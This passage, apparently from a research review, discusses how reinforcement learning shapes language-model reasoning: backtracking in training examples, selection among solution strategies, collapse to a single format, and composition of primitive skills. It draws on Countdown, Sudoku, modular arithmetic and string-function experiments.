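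One backtrack was also best for Qwen3.5-2B on Countdown. It scored 35.2% with none, 47.6% with one, 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three. In a small test on the MATH dataset, a stronger model rewrote the standard solutions to include one error and its correction. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 25.7% after priming with the rewritten solutions and 20.8% after priming with the originals. The stronger model might also have explained the mathematics better, and the test did not include error-free rewrites to rule this out.

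### Whether the examples must be correct

Cai and colleagues found that priming a model on its own wrong solutions before RL works about as well as priming it on its right ones. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final scores were three points apart. The researchers also tested priming on longer Countdown responses written by QwQ-32B, which they sorted into those with a right answer, a wrong answer or no readable answer. The rewards for all three groups converged during RL, and even the wrong responses led to slightly better results than RL alone.

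One response from a model primed on mismatched solutions suggests why that priming failed. The model abandoned a line of arithmetic, went back, arrived at 933 and wrote that this "matches the problem statement". It had learned the wording of backtracking but not how to check a result against the target, which is what makes backtracking useful.

### One long search or several short attempts

Qin and colleagues asked whether backtracking is worth the compute it takes when a model could start again instead. They ran a depth-first search on 500,000 Countdown questions and solved 285,000 of them (57%). They then trained one model on all the search traces, including the failures, and another on direct solutions to the solved questions. Both models had only 17 million parameters and were trained from scratch.

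At test time, the search model wrote one response of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made several independent attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them succeeded. This scoring would overstate the direct model's performance on tasks where answers are harder to check.

Qin and colleagues matched long searches with repeated short attempts by the number of arithmetic operations. Longer responses require more computation per token because the model processes each new token using all the earlier ones. By their formula, one search of 4,096 tokens takes about as much computation as 11 attempts of 512 tokens, although eight such attempts would contain the same number of tokens.

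At equal compute, the direct model did better on Countdown and the search model did better on hard Sudoku. The Countdown result is consistent with the earlier advantage for search traces, because here the direct model could use the same compute to make more attempts.

Imitating one fixed method also held the search model back on Countdown. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the original program. At its longest response length it solved 51% of the 200 test puzzles, compared with the program's 57%, and search models with up to 144 million parameters did no better. The direct model improved with size and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.

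Training on a mixture of 32 search methods helped, but the direct model remained ahead. Shortening the traces worked better. Qin and colleagues left out one intermediate step, which the model then had to work out internally, and the model solved 124 puzzles, roughly matching the direct model. The full traces had therefore wasted tokens on a step the model could do without writing it out.

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train on examples that contain a wrong step followed by a signal to go back. They leave the wrong step out of the loss so that the model learns to recognise the error without learning to make it. They report a gain of over 40% on Countdown compared with SFT on optimal solutions, though part of this may come from a search over several sampled continuations at test time.

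### What changes after RL

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models with GRPO on the questions they had already seen. The search model improved at every response length and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at the longest. The original search had solved 57%, so RL had found a better way to search than the one in the examples. The search model might already have been able to find these solutions before RL, but Qin and colleagues did not check by sampling it repeatedly.

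RL raised the direct model's single-attempt accuracy to 42.5%, mostly by making it reliable on puzzles it could already solve within 64 attempts. However, its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less. This trade-off resembles the crossing pass@k curves that Yue and colleagues found in larger models.

Qin and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both find that, with one response per puzzle after RL, backtracking examples give a much better result on Countdown than direct solutions. The case for direct solutions depends on sampling many attempts per puzzle before RL makes them less varied. After GRPO, the search model was only about as accurate as the direct model had been before GRPO with repeated attempts.

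RL can sometimes develop backtracking without examples of it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyses a simple model that walks through a graph with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K sections, with L parallel links across each section. After SFT on shortest paths, the model still wanders when it needs to leave a wrong branch, and its expected search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. RL with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length teaches it to walk straight back, which reduces the growth to W × K. But the pretrained model already took backward steps at random, which RL could then reinforce. Qwen apparently had no comparable starting point on Sudoku.

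For models that already reason at length, RL may change which responses contain backtracking more than it changes the overall amount. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that RL left the overall frequency of backtracking almost unchanged in a physics model, but raised it in correct responses and lowered it in incorrect ones. This shift may have occurred because the correct responses included harder problems after RL. SFT made responses longer but reduced the frequency of backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, so length alone is a poor measure of how much a model searches.

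### When backtracking should pay off

Suppose a solution requires n choices and the model makes each one correctly with probability p. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so the model needs 1/p^n attempts on average and makes about n/p^n choices in total. If it could instead backtrack, noticing every mistake immediately and retrying only that choice, it would make about n/p choices on average. With p = 0.9, solving a problem with n = 3 takes about 4.1 choices with fresh attempts and 3.3 with backtracking. With n = 60, it takes about 33,000 with fresh attempts and 67 with backtracking.

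Backtracking should therefore help most on deep problems, provided the model can tell early that it has gone wrong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove a version of this in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. If a model can identify the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. If it only finds errors in the second half of the solution, its first choice gets no better even after exponentially many attempts.

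Countdown with four numbers is shallow, and its errors show up late. There are 24 possible first operations, and each leads to 12 × 4 = 48 possible final results. A depth-first search that starts with a wrong operation may have to go through dozens of dead ends before it changes that operation, whereas each new attempt can start with a different one. Sudoku is much deeper, but a wrong digit can leave another cell with no legal digit long before the board is full.

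Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by joining two Countdown puzzles together. The player had to combine four numbers to reach an intermediate target, then combine that result with three more numbers to reach the final target. The direct model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. The intermediate target also made errors visible sooner, so this test doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of earlier error detection. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The search model's advantage shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result for smaller models was unclear.

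The quality of the examples may also explain part of the difference between the games. The Sudoku program combined search with seven strategies that human players use and solved 98% of its puzzles, so the model had a much better method to imitate on Sudoku than on Countdown.

The results from Cai and colleagues fit the prediction only loosely. An ARC puzzle mainly requires one choice, the right rule, so backtracking saves no earlier work. Countdown requires a few choices and Sudoku many, and the best number of backtracks rises from ARC to Countdown to Sudoku. But the calculation can't explain why one backtrack should be worse than none on Sudoku, or why two should be worse than none for Qwen3.5-2B on Countdown. The best number probably depends on the model and on how the examples present the search.

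Some problems require one long response. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the model must decide which of two end points is connected to a starting point by a long path. In the paper's simplified account of reasoning, an attempt that can inspect less than about half the path's length does no better than chance, and neither does a majority vote over many such attempts.

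A model can also stop exploring during a long response. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with repeated revisions of an earlier answer, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models. Independent answers did better on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not reduce accuracy, so length was not the main cause of the gap. When the models could see their previous answers, they thought less and often repeated them. On one problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer and again as its eighth, with nearly the same working.

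## One strategy or several: what RL selects among

A strategy is the method a model uses to solve a problem, such as working forwards from the data or backwards from the goal. Behaviours such as backtracking can appear with almost any strategy. A response can contain several behaviours, but it usually follows one strategy at a time, so the more attempts use one strategy, the fewer use the others.

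*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* uses this competition to define a strategy. Two responses belong to the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely, and if training on any third response affects both in nearly the same way. The researchers tested the definition on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to MATH problems. Solutions that used the same method, as judged by another language model, tended to reinforce each other, while those that used different methods had little effect on each other or worked against each other.

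### One problem solved both ways

Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed their symbolic arithmetic task so they could control which strategies a model had learned before RL. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts (10 + 10 = 9, for example). Each problem also randomly relabels the numbers from 0 to 10, so the model can't rely on arithmetic it memorised in pretraining. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the result instead and has to find the starting number.

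One of their evaluation problems, with the labels decoded, is to start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4:

| Working forwards | Working backwards |
|---|---|
| 7 + 3 = 10 | Call the result x. To undo "multiply by 4", multiply by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 = 1. This gives 3x. |
| 10 + 10 = 20 = 9 | Undo "add 10": 3x − 10 |
| 9 × 4 = 36 = 3 | Undo "add 3": 3x − 13 = 3x + 9 |
| The result is 3. | This must equal the starting number, so 3x + 9 = 7, which gives x = 3. |

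Both methods work, but the second requires algebra. If the problem gave the result and asked for the starting number, working backwards would be easy: 3 × 3 = 9, then 9 − 10 = 10, then 10 − 3 = 7. Working forwards would mean solving 4x + 8 = 3.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations. One version trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and a mixed version on one solution per problem, with the direction chosen at random. On new problems of the same length, each single-strategy version solved nearly all the problems that suited its strategy and roughly 55–65% of the others. The mixed version also scored about 80% overall, because it had learned both strategies but picked between them at random.

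### Choosing a strategy and improving one

The next stage was GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. For comparison, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same checkpoints on problems with two to five. These are the scores on the longer problems:

| Version | Problems | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | All | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
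| | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | All | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | All | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |
| | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

(The overall scores in the fourth column imply a smaller share of evaluation problems than in the other two, so the scores by problem type are safer to compare.)

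The forward-only checkpoint had the best overall score before RL but gained only 1.3 points from training on the longer problems. The mixed checkpoint started ten points lower and gained 48.7. The forward-only checkpoint had almost nothing left to learn on evaluation problems, and RL did not teach it a better way to solve inversion problems.

RL improved the mixed version in two ways. The model learned to select forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems, which took only about 40 training steps. It also got better at a strategy it already had, which took longer and required harder problems. The backward-only version isolates this second effect, because it had no other strategy to select. Its score on long inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after RL on long problems, but fell after RL on short ones. It already solved nearly all short inversion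 problems, so most groups of rollouts would have been entirely correct and provided no training signal.

The table suggests that selection and improved execution contributed about equally to the mixed version's gain, though Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard selection as the main source. If the mixed version had always chosen the right strategy but carried it out only as well as the single-strategy checkpoints did before RL, it would have scored about 70%. By this rough estimate, selection accounts for 23 points of the gain and improved execution for the other 26. Selection explains most of the gain on evaluation problems, while improved execution explains most of it on inversion problems. RL could select between the strategies only because the model had already learned both.

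A count of strategies across a whole test set can hide this kind of selection. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL training set, about 90% of the model's solutions worked forwards. The model still reasoned backwards on problems suited to that approach and solved nearly all the problems, but the count alone makes it look as if the model had abandoned backward reasoning.

The results held for arithmetic modulo 13 and, for the mixed version, for problems with up to 15 operations. No new strategy appeared during RL in any of these experiments.

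### When RL settles on a single option

In other experiments, RL has pushed models towards answering everything in one way. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Most of the pretraining mixtures combined general mathematical text and code with one or more of three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two recognisable styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in words. Zhao and colleagues then ran RL, mostly with PPO, on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

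Within the first pass through the RL problems, a small model pretrained on all three collections came to write almost every solution in the TinyGSM format. Accuracy also rose most during that pass. In most runs, the format that became dominant was the one with the highest accuracy at the start.

However, RL does not always select the most common format or the most accurate one. One small model was trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before RL, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its solutions and the TinyGSM format for 28%, but RL moved it to the TinyGSM format. Another model was trained on OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It started with a similar split, and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, yet RL moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell.

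RL instead moved the billion-parameter model to solutions in words, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. It still finished with a higher score than the small model pretrained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at solving problems in words, so the initially weaker format may have had more room to improve.

The experiment shows how RL can remove alternatives, although a format is not quite a strategy, since a program and a paragraph can carry out the same calculation. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the solutions written in words without reducing accuracy, and it prevented the small drop in pass@64 seen with the weaker penalty.

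*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where settling on one option is the right outcome. The main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. In pretraining, a share p of the examples showed every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the steps correctly but could not learn to answer directly, so their short answers were guesses that were right half the time.

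The effect of RL on this mixture is easy to calculate if each round keeps only the correct responses and fine-tunes the model on them. Long solutions make up p of all responses and are always right. Short ones make up 1 − p and are right half the time. The share of long solutions among the correct responses is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

This doubles the odds of a long solution, p/(1 − p), in every round. More generally, each round multiplies the odds between two strategies by the ratio of their success rates, so a strategy that succeeds 90% of the time gains only slowly on one that succeeds 80% of the time.

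Before RL, a user who always takes the model's most likely next token may never see the better strategy of writing a long solution. If the model's first number matches the first number in the list, as it would in a long solution, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Stopping is therefore more likely when p is below 1/3. If p starts at 0.01, doubling it six times raises it above 1/3, and the model then appears to solve the task suddenly.

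Transformers trained with GRPO behaved similarly. When the lists had 50 numbers and a quarter of the pretraining examples contained long solutions, continued pretraining left accuracy at chance, while RL quickly raised it to 100%. But RL could make the long solution more frequent only if the model had already learned it. When Tsilivis and colleagues pretrained models to multiply seven-digit numbers and only 10% of the examples showed the working, the models never learned the long solution and RL failed.

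### Why the best strategy can lose

Chen, Li and Zou explain both kinds of result with the same theory. In their two-stage model, the optimum under a weak KL penalty gives nearly all the probability on each question to the reasoning pattern with the highest success rate on that question. The model therefore settles on a single pattern if that pattern is best on every question, and otherwise learns routing, where it matches its strategy to the problem.

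The optimum doesn't tell us how long training takes to get there. In a simplified model without a KL penalty, the push that training gives a pattern is

its share of attempts × (its success rate − the model's average accuracy).

Suppose a model uses method A on 5% of its attempts, B on 70% and C on 25%, with success rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. Its average accuracy is 63%. The push on each method is its frequency times its advantage over that average, which gives 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 0.014 for A and 0.70 × 0.17 ≈ 0.119 for B, nearly nine times as large. At first, A becomes less common even though it is the most accurate method. It can recover only after B has displaced C, and by then its advantage over the average is much smaller.

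Chen, Li and Zou prove that A eventually dominates, but their upper bound on how long this takes grows extremely fast as A becomes rarer at the start. The problem is worse when training uses a limited number of rollouts, because A may stop appearing altogether. SFT can help by making A more common before RL. In their experiments on long arithmetic expressions, the mix of patterns in the SFT data determined whether RL found the best one quickly or only after a delay.

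The theory assumes that each pattern's success rate stays fixed. This was roughly true in some of the experiments reported with the theory, especially on an easy version of Countdown, but not for backward reasoning in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task. It also may not hold for the billion-parameter model in *Echo Chamber*, where the format that became dominant was not the most accurate at the start. The theory also doesn't easily explain why more copies of OpenMathInstruct1 changed which format became dominant in the small models, which began RL with similar shares of each format.

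*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when two strategies are equally accurate, the reward does not favor keeping both, so which one survives depends on the details of training. A reward for accuracy also ignores how many tokens a strategy uses. In *ARM* (2025), GRPO made a model that had learned several reasoning formats rely more on long written reasoning, the most accurate format, and explore shorter formats less. *ARM* proposes multiplying each rollout's reward by the group size divided by the number of rollouts in the same format. In a group of eight, a format that appears once gets a factor of 8, and one that appears four times gets a factor of 2.

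### What makes routing possible

Routing is unusually useful in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task. Judging by the single-strategy checkpoints, forward reasoning succeeds about eight times as often as backward reasoning on long evaluation problems, while backward reasoning succeeds nearly four times as often on inversion problems. Each problem type therefore strongly favors a different strategy, and the wording of the problem makes its type obvious. Tsilivis and colleagues' task has no such conflict, because writing out the steps is the better choice for every list. In *Echo Chamber*, the model could answer any GSM8K problem in any of the formats, so it probably had little to gain from switching between them.

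A model must also be able to change its preference on one kind of problem without changing it on all the others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive how preferences spread in a simple model with fixed internal features. Suppose that training on one problem multiplies the odds of forward over backward reasoning by F. On a second problem, the odds change by

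F^c,

where c measures how much the features of the two problems overlap. If F is 100, an overlap of 0.5 makes the odds on the second problem ten times as high, and an overlap of zero leaves them unchanged. Low overlap lets the model keep a different preference for each problem. High overlap helps if the same strategy works on both, but otherwise it can suppress the only strategy that works on the second problem. A real language model also changes its features during training, so the formula is only a guide.

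The training settings matter too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried all four combinations of two group sizes and two KL penalty strengths. At their usual learning rate, the mixed version finished with a reward of 96–98% in all four. At five times that rate, it reached 96% in one and 51–54% in the other three. The lower scores are close to what a single strategy achieves, so the larger updates may have eliminated one strategy before the model learned when to use it. The final reward alone can't confirm this.

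### Varied solutions on less artificial tasks

Mathematics and programming problems rarely come with two clearly labelled strategies. To study RL's effect on such problems, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions and had a language model group the responses by "route", meaning how a response represents the problem and the main idea it uses. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three routes, while all 16 responses after RL used binary search.

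However, 12.7% of the responses after RL followed a route that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to that question. Some of these routes may have been rare rather than new, since 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a route that the model uses 5% of the time. Even so, RL does more than strengthen the route that was already most common.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether learning more varied solutions before RL also helps on a wider range of tasks. They described each solution by the kinds of steps it contains and their order. They then selected two SFT sets of the same target size from one pool of correct solutions. The step sequences were varied in one set and similar in the other. They trained separate copies of OLMo3-7B on the two sets, then gave each copy the same RL on 384 kinds of puzzle.

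On the 321 kinds of puzzle absent from the SFT data, the model trained on varied routes scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other model solved. Choosing varied solutions also helped when one model, rather than several, had written them all, raising average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

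The comparison with similar routes probably exaggerates the benefit over ordinary practice, because Zhang, Wu and Li took the similar solutions from one dense region of the pool, which made that set unusually narrow. Their method also beat random selection and several other methods on three public collections of reasoning data, but by smaller relative margins of 1.2% to 10.8%. Their measure of a route also reflects differences in wording and in behaviours such as checking, so the gains may not come entirely from a wider choice of strategies.

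They suggest that varied examples help because the model then solves more problems on some attempts but not others, and GRPO needs that mix. Before RL, the model trained on varied routes both succeeded and failed on 54.7% of a sample of mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for the other model, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. The sample had only 64 problems, so the difference is five problems.

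*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* argues that the loss of strategies can eventually ruin a model. In its experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and four variants rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. The paper attributes the drop to RL concentrating on a single strategy for each problem. That can't be harmful in itself, though, because the mixed model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment also settled on one strategy for each type of problem and solved nearly all the problems. The harm more likely comes from losing strategies that the model needs for other problems.

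To prevent the drop, the researchers had another language model suggest several methods for each training problem. They sampled a separate group of rollouts for each method and added a term that keeps any one method from dominating. This improved results by up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. Some of the gain may come from the suggestions themselves, which could include methods the model would not have tried.

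### Strategies that disappear on unfamiliar problems

A model can learn the right strategy in training and still fail to use it on a new kind of problem. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* shows this with a task in which the model sees a function's code and a string of digits the function produced, and must find several inputs that would produce that string. The model can either derive the inputs or guess whole strings and check them.

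The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions, asking for two inputs each time. On new functions of a similar kind, the model scored about 91% and derived its answers in 85% of responses. They then made the test harder in four ways. When the only change was asking for more inputs, the score stayed above 80%. On the hardest test, where the functions also changed the length of the string, the model derived its answers less than half the time and scored 6%. In most of its failures on the harder tests, the model kept guessing until it reached the token limit.

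More training on functions of the same kind did not solve the problem, but it helped to use functions with exactly one possible input for each output in half the training problems. These problems were not clearly harder, and they were less like the test because they asked for only one answer. But guessing almost never worked on them, because only one of the 10,000 four-digit strings is correct. By the same reasoning as for the lists of 1s and −1s, a larger gap between the success rates of derivation and guessing makes RL favour derivation more strongly.

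Averaged over three runs, the score on the hardest test rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of responses that used derivation rose from 48.3% to 93.3%. A change of strategy can't account for the whole improvement. The first model's derivations earned at most 11% of the available marks on average, which assumes that all its points came from derivation. The second model's earned at least 16%, so the model must also have become better at carrying out derivations.

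The two models also seem to choose their strategies at different times. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from each model's internal activations. It did better than chance before the first model had written any reasoning, but only after the second had gone through the function. The first model may therefore have been choosing a strategy from superficial features of the prompt, which would explain why its choices became unreliable when the problems changed.

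The model used derivation most often when single-answer problems made up three quarters of the training set, but it scored lower than with an even split. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem asked for, probably because it had practised less on problems with several answers.

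## Component skills: when RL builds strategies the base model lacks

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear when they ran RL on models that already knew at least one complete method, forward or backward reasoning. A model that has only the primitives, such as single arithmetic operations, is a harder test of whether RL can build a new strategy.

Composition means using several primitives in one solution, with the result of each step feeding into the next. The boundary between one skill and the next is partly the researcher's choice.

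A model that has every primitive may still fail to produce a complete solution, because the chance of producing all the parts in one attempt shrinks exponentially with the number of parts. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different objective that can combine parts from separate attempts. Under the usual objective, the model needs some other way to reach its first complete solution.

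### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that let them teach the primitives separately. They wrote 25 Python functions that each transform a string, and gave them uninformative names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character between angle quotation marks. In each problem, the model must give the output of a single function or a nested combination, such as func_15(func_16("aab")), which gives «a»«b».

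They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions by rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains the model on its own correct responses. The prompts included each function's code when the model generated the responses, but the code was removed for training, so the model had to memorise what each function name meant. They then ran GRPO on problems that showed only the names. RL used some of the functions and the test used the rest, so the model had never practised combining the test functions.

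RL on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25%, and on longer chains it was close to zero. After RL on pairs, the model solved 64% of new pairs. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the RL training included no chains longer than two.

The two models also failed in different ways. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to problems with three functions. After RL on single functions, the model mostly either ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, or misread how the functions were nested. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the composition, and most of its failures came from getting a single function wrong.

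The starting checkpoint could already solve most pairs of functions given enough attempts, and the gap between it and the RL-trained model shrank with more attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks. On chains of five functions, the gap widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this kind of gain because they trained and tested models on problems the base models could already solve.

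RL could start here from pairs that the model sometimes got right, so it did not have to build composition from nothing. The skill then extended surprisingly far, to longer chains and to functions not used in RL training.

The benefit of RL on strings even extended to Countdown. Yuan and colleagues taught some of their models the basic skills of Countdown, but ran RL only on strings. Without RL, a model with these skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had the same RL on pairs but had not been taught the Countdown skills failed completely. RL on pairs may have taught a general skill of composition. It may also have taught something simpler, such as dealing with every part of a question before answering, which the earlier models often failed to do.

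### When RL did not combine the parts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with their modular arithmetic task. They chained several problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. In their two-part example, with the labels decoded, the first problem is 5x = 5, so x = 1. The second is x + y = 1, so y = 0.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ordinary problems with two to five operations. They also fine-tuned one version on two-part problems with a single operation in each part. They then trained both versions with RL on chains of three to five parts. The version trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it could solve each kind of problem separately. The researchers conclude that RL can extend a model's ability to compose but cannot teach it from scratch, and they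 note the tension with the string experiment.

RL started from problems of different lengths in the two experiments, which makes their results less contradictory than they look. In the string experiment, it started with the shortest possible composition. In the arithmetic experiment, it started with three-part problems, so the version without two-part examples had to make a larger jump. If that version never solved any of these problems during training, GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce. Starting RL with two-part problems would have made the arithmetic experiment more comparable to the string experiment.

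The arithmetic model could also already do some composition, since it carried out up to five operations in a row within one problem. It apparently lacked the habit of finishing one problem, keeping the answer and using it in another. A model can therefore combine skills at one scale but fail to do so at a larger one.

Other experiments suggest that RL on separate skills is rarely enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on individual mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but that the gains seldom carried over to problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded the model for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation. It found that RL on separate tasks did not reliably help with compound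 ones, whereas RL on compound tasks improved both.

However, rewarding a model for combining skills does not make up for skills it lacks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studies questions that require a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. RL generalised well only when the starting checkpoint could already use both kinds of fact. A model trained with SFT on the two skills separately learned both but did poorly on the combined task.

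### Two measurements of a starting checkpoint

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the conflicting results come from checkpoints in different states, and proposes two measurements to tell those states apart. Full-solution support is effective support for complete solutions, which pass@k can estimate. Primitive coverage is how well the checkpoint carries out each necessary step without having to link the steps together.

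To measure primitive coverage, one splits a known solution into steps and tests each separately. The prompt gives the intermediate result so far and names the next operation. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the success rates on the separate steps, primitive coverage is

c = min(q₁, q₂, …).

A checkpoint that succeeds on three steps 99%, 95% and 40% of the time solves the whole problem in at most 40% of attempts, because all three steps must succeed.

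The two measurements give three main regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitives | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Ordinary RL, which mainly raises pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | RL if some attempts succeed; otherwise examples of composition, easier problems, hints or partial rewards |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | Missing or unreliable | Mid-training, SFT or distillation to teach the primitives |

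A checkpoint could also appear to solve whole problems while failing at the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may be using a different method or a memorised answer, or the test of the individual steps may be flawed.

Another diagnostic is to give the checkpoint the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. A large improvement over solving the problem from scratch suggests that the model struggles to find or connect the steps, though the improvement could also come from having fewer chances to make a mistake.

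### What happened with only the primitives

Qu tested the framework on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. In the opposite order, G gives 78213 and then F gives 82137. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. The model earned the reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

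Three small models each had six kinds of preparation, followed by the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows accuracy with one attempt on 150 new problems, before and after RL, with the scores after RL averaged over three runs:

| Taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
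| F, 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The fourth row matters most for the dispute. All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly when tested on each alone, but none solved a single composition in 64 attempts at each of the 150 problems. Both Qwen models were still at zero after RL. A hundred examples of composition were enough to raise Qwen3-1.7B's score after RL from zero to 45.2%.

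Gemma reached 47.6% without any such examples. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a model would fail all 9,600 attempts on the test problems about 64% of the time, so Gemma's test score of zero before RL did not mean that it had no successes to learn from.

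This explanation came after the result, and Qu gives the count only for Gemma. A count of zero for the two Qwen models would make the explanation more convincing. Gemma's score after RL is also hard to interpret, because allowing 64 attempts raised it only to 50.0%. Either RL taught the model to solve about half of the problems reliably and none of the others, or it worked very well in some runs and failed in others.

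The third row fits the framework less well. Models taught only F and 300 compositions almost always failed at G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved them. After RL, Qwen2.5 scored higher with this preparation (39.9%) than when it had learned both primitives and seen 100 compositions (31.1%). Before RL, it had also solved slightly more problems within 64 attempts with this preparation (9.3% against 7.3%). In this comparison, full-solution support, but not primitive coverage, predicted which preparation would score higher. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does.

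The primitives did matter earlier. A hundred compositions had no effect on models that had never learned G, but gave all three models that had learned it some complete solutions. With 300 compositions, models that had never learned G scored less than 1% before RL, while those that had learned it scored at least 19%. Knowing the primitives therefore greatly reduced how many examples a model needed before RL could improve it.

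The task has only 22 sequences of two to four operations that contain both F and G, so 100 examples could have shown a model most of them. In mathematics, a model would see only a tiny share of the possible combinations, and people could split the same solution into steps in several ways.

### Better steps can be enough

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give an account in which RL makes new problems solvable without any practice at composition. If a solution has M steps, and the model's success on each is independent of the others, then

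P(correct) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step M).

A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. If RL raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8% of the time, about 69 times as often. Gains on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability on long problems.

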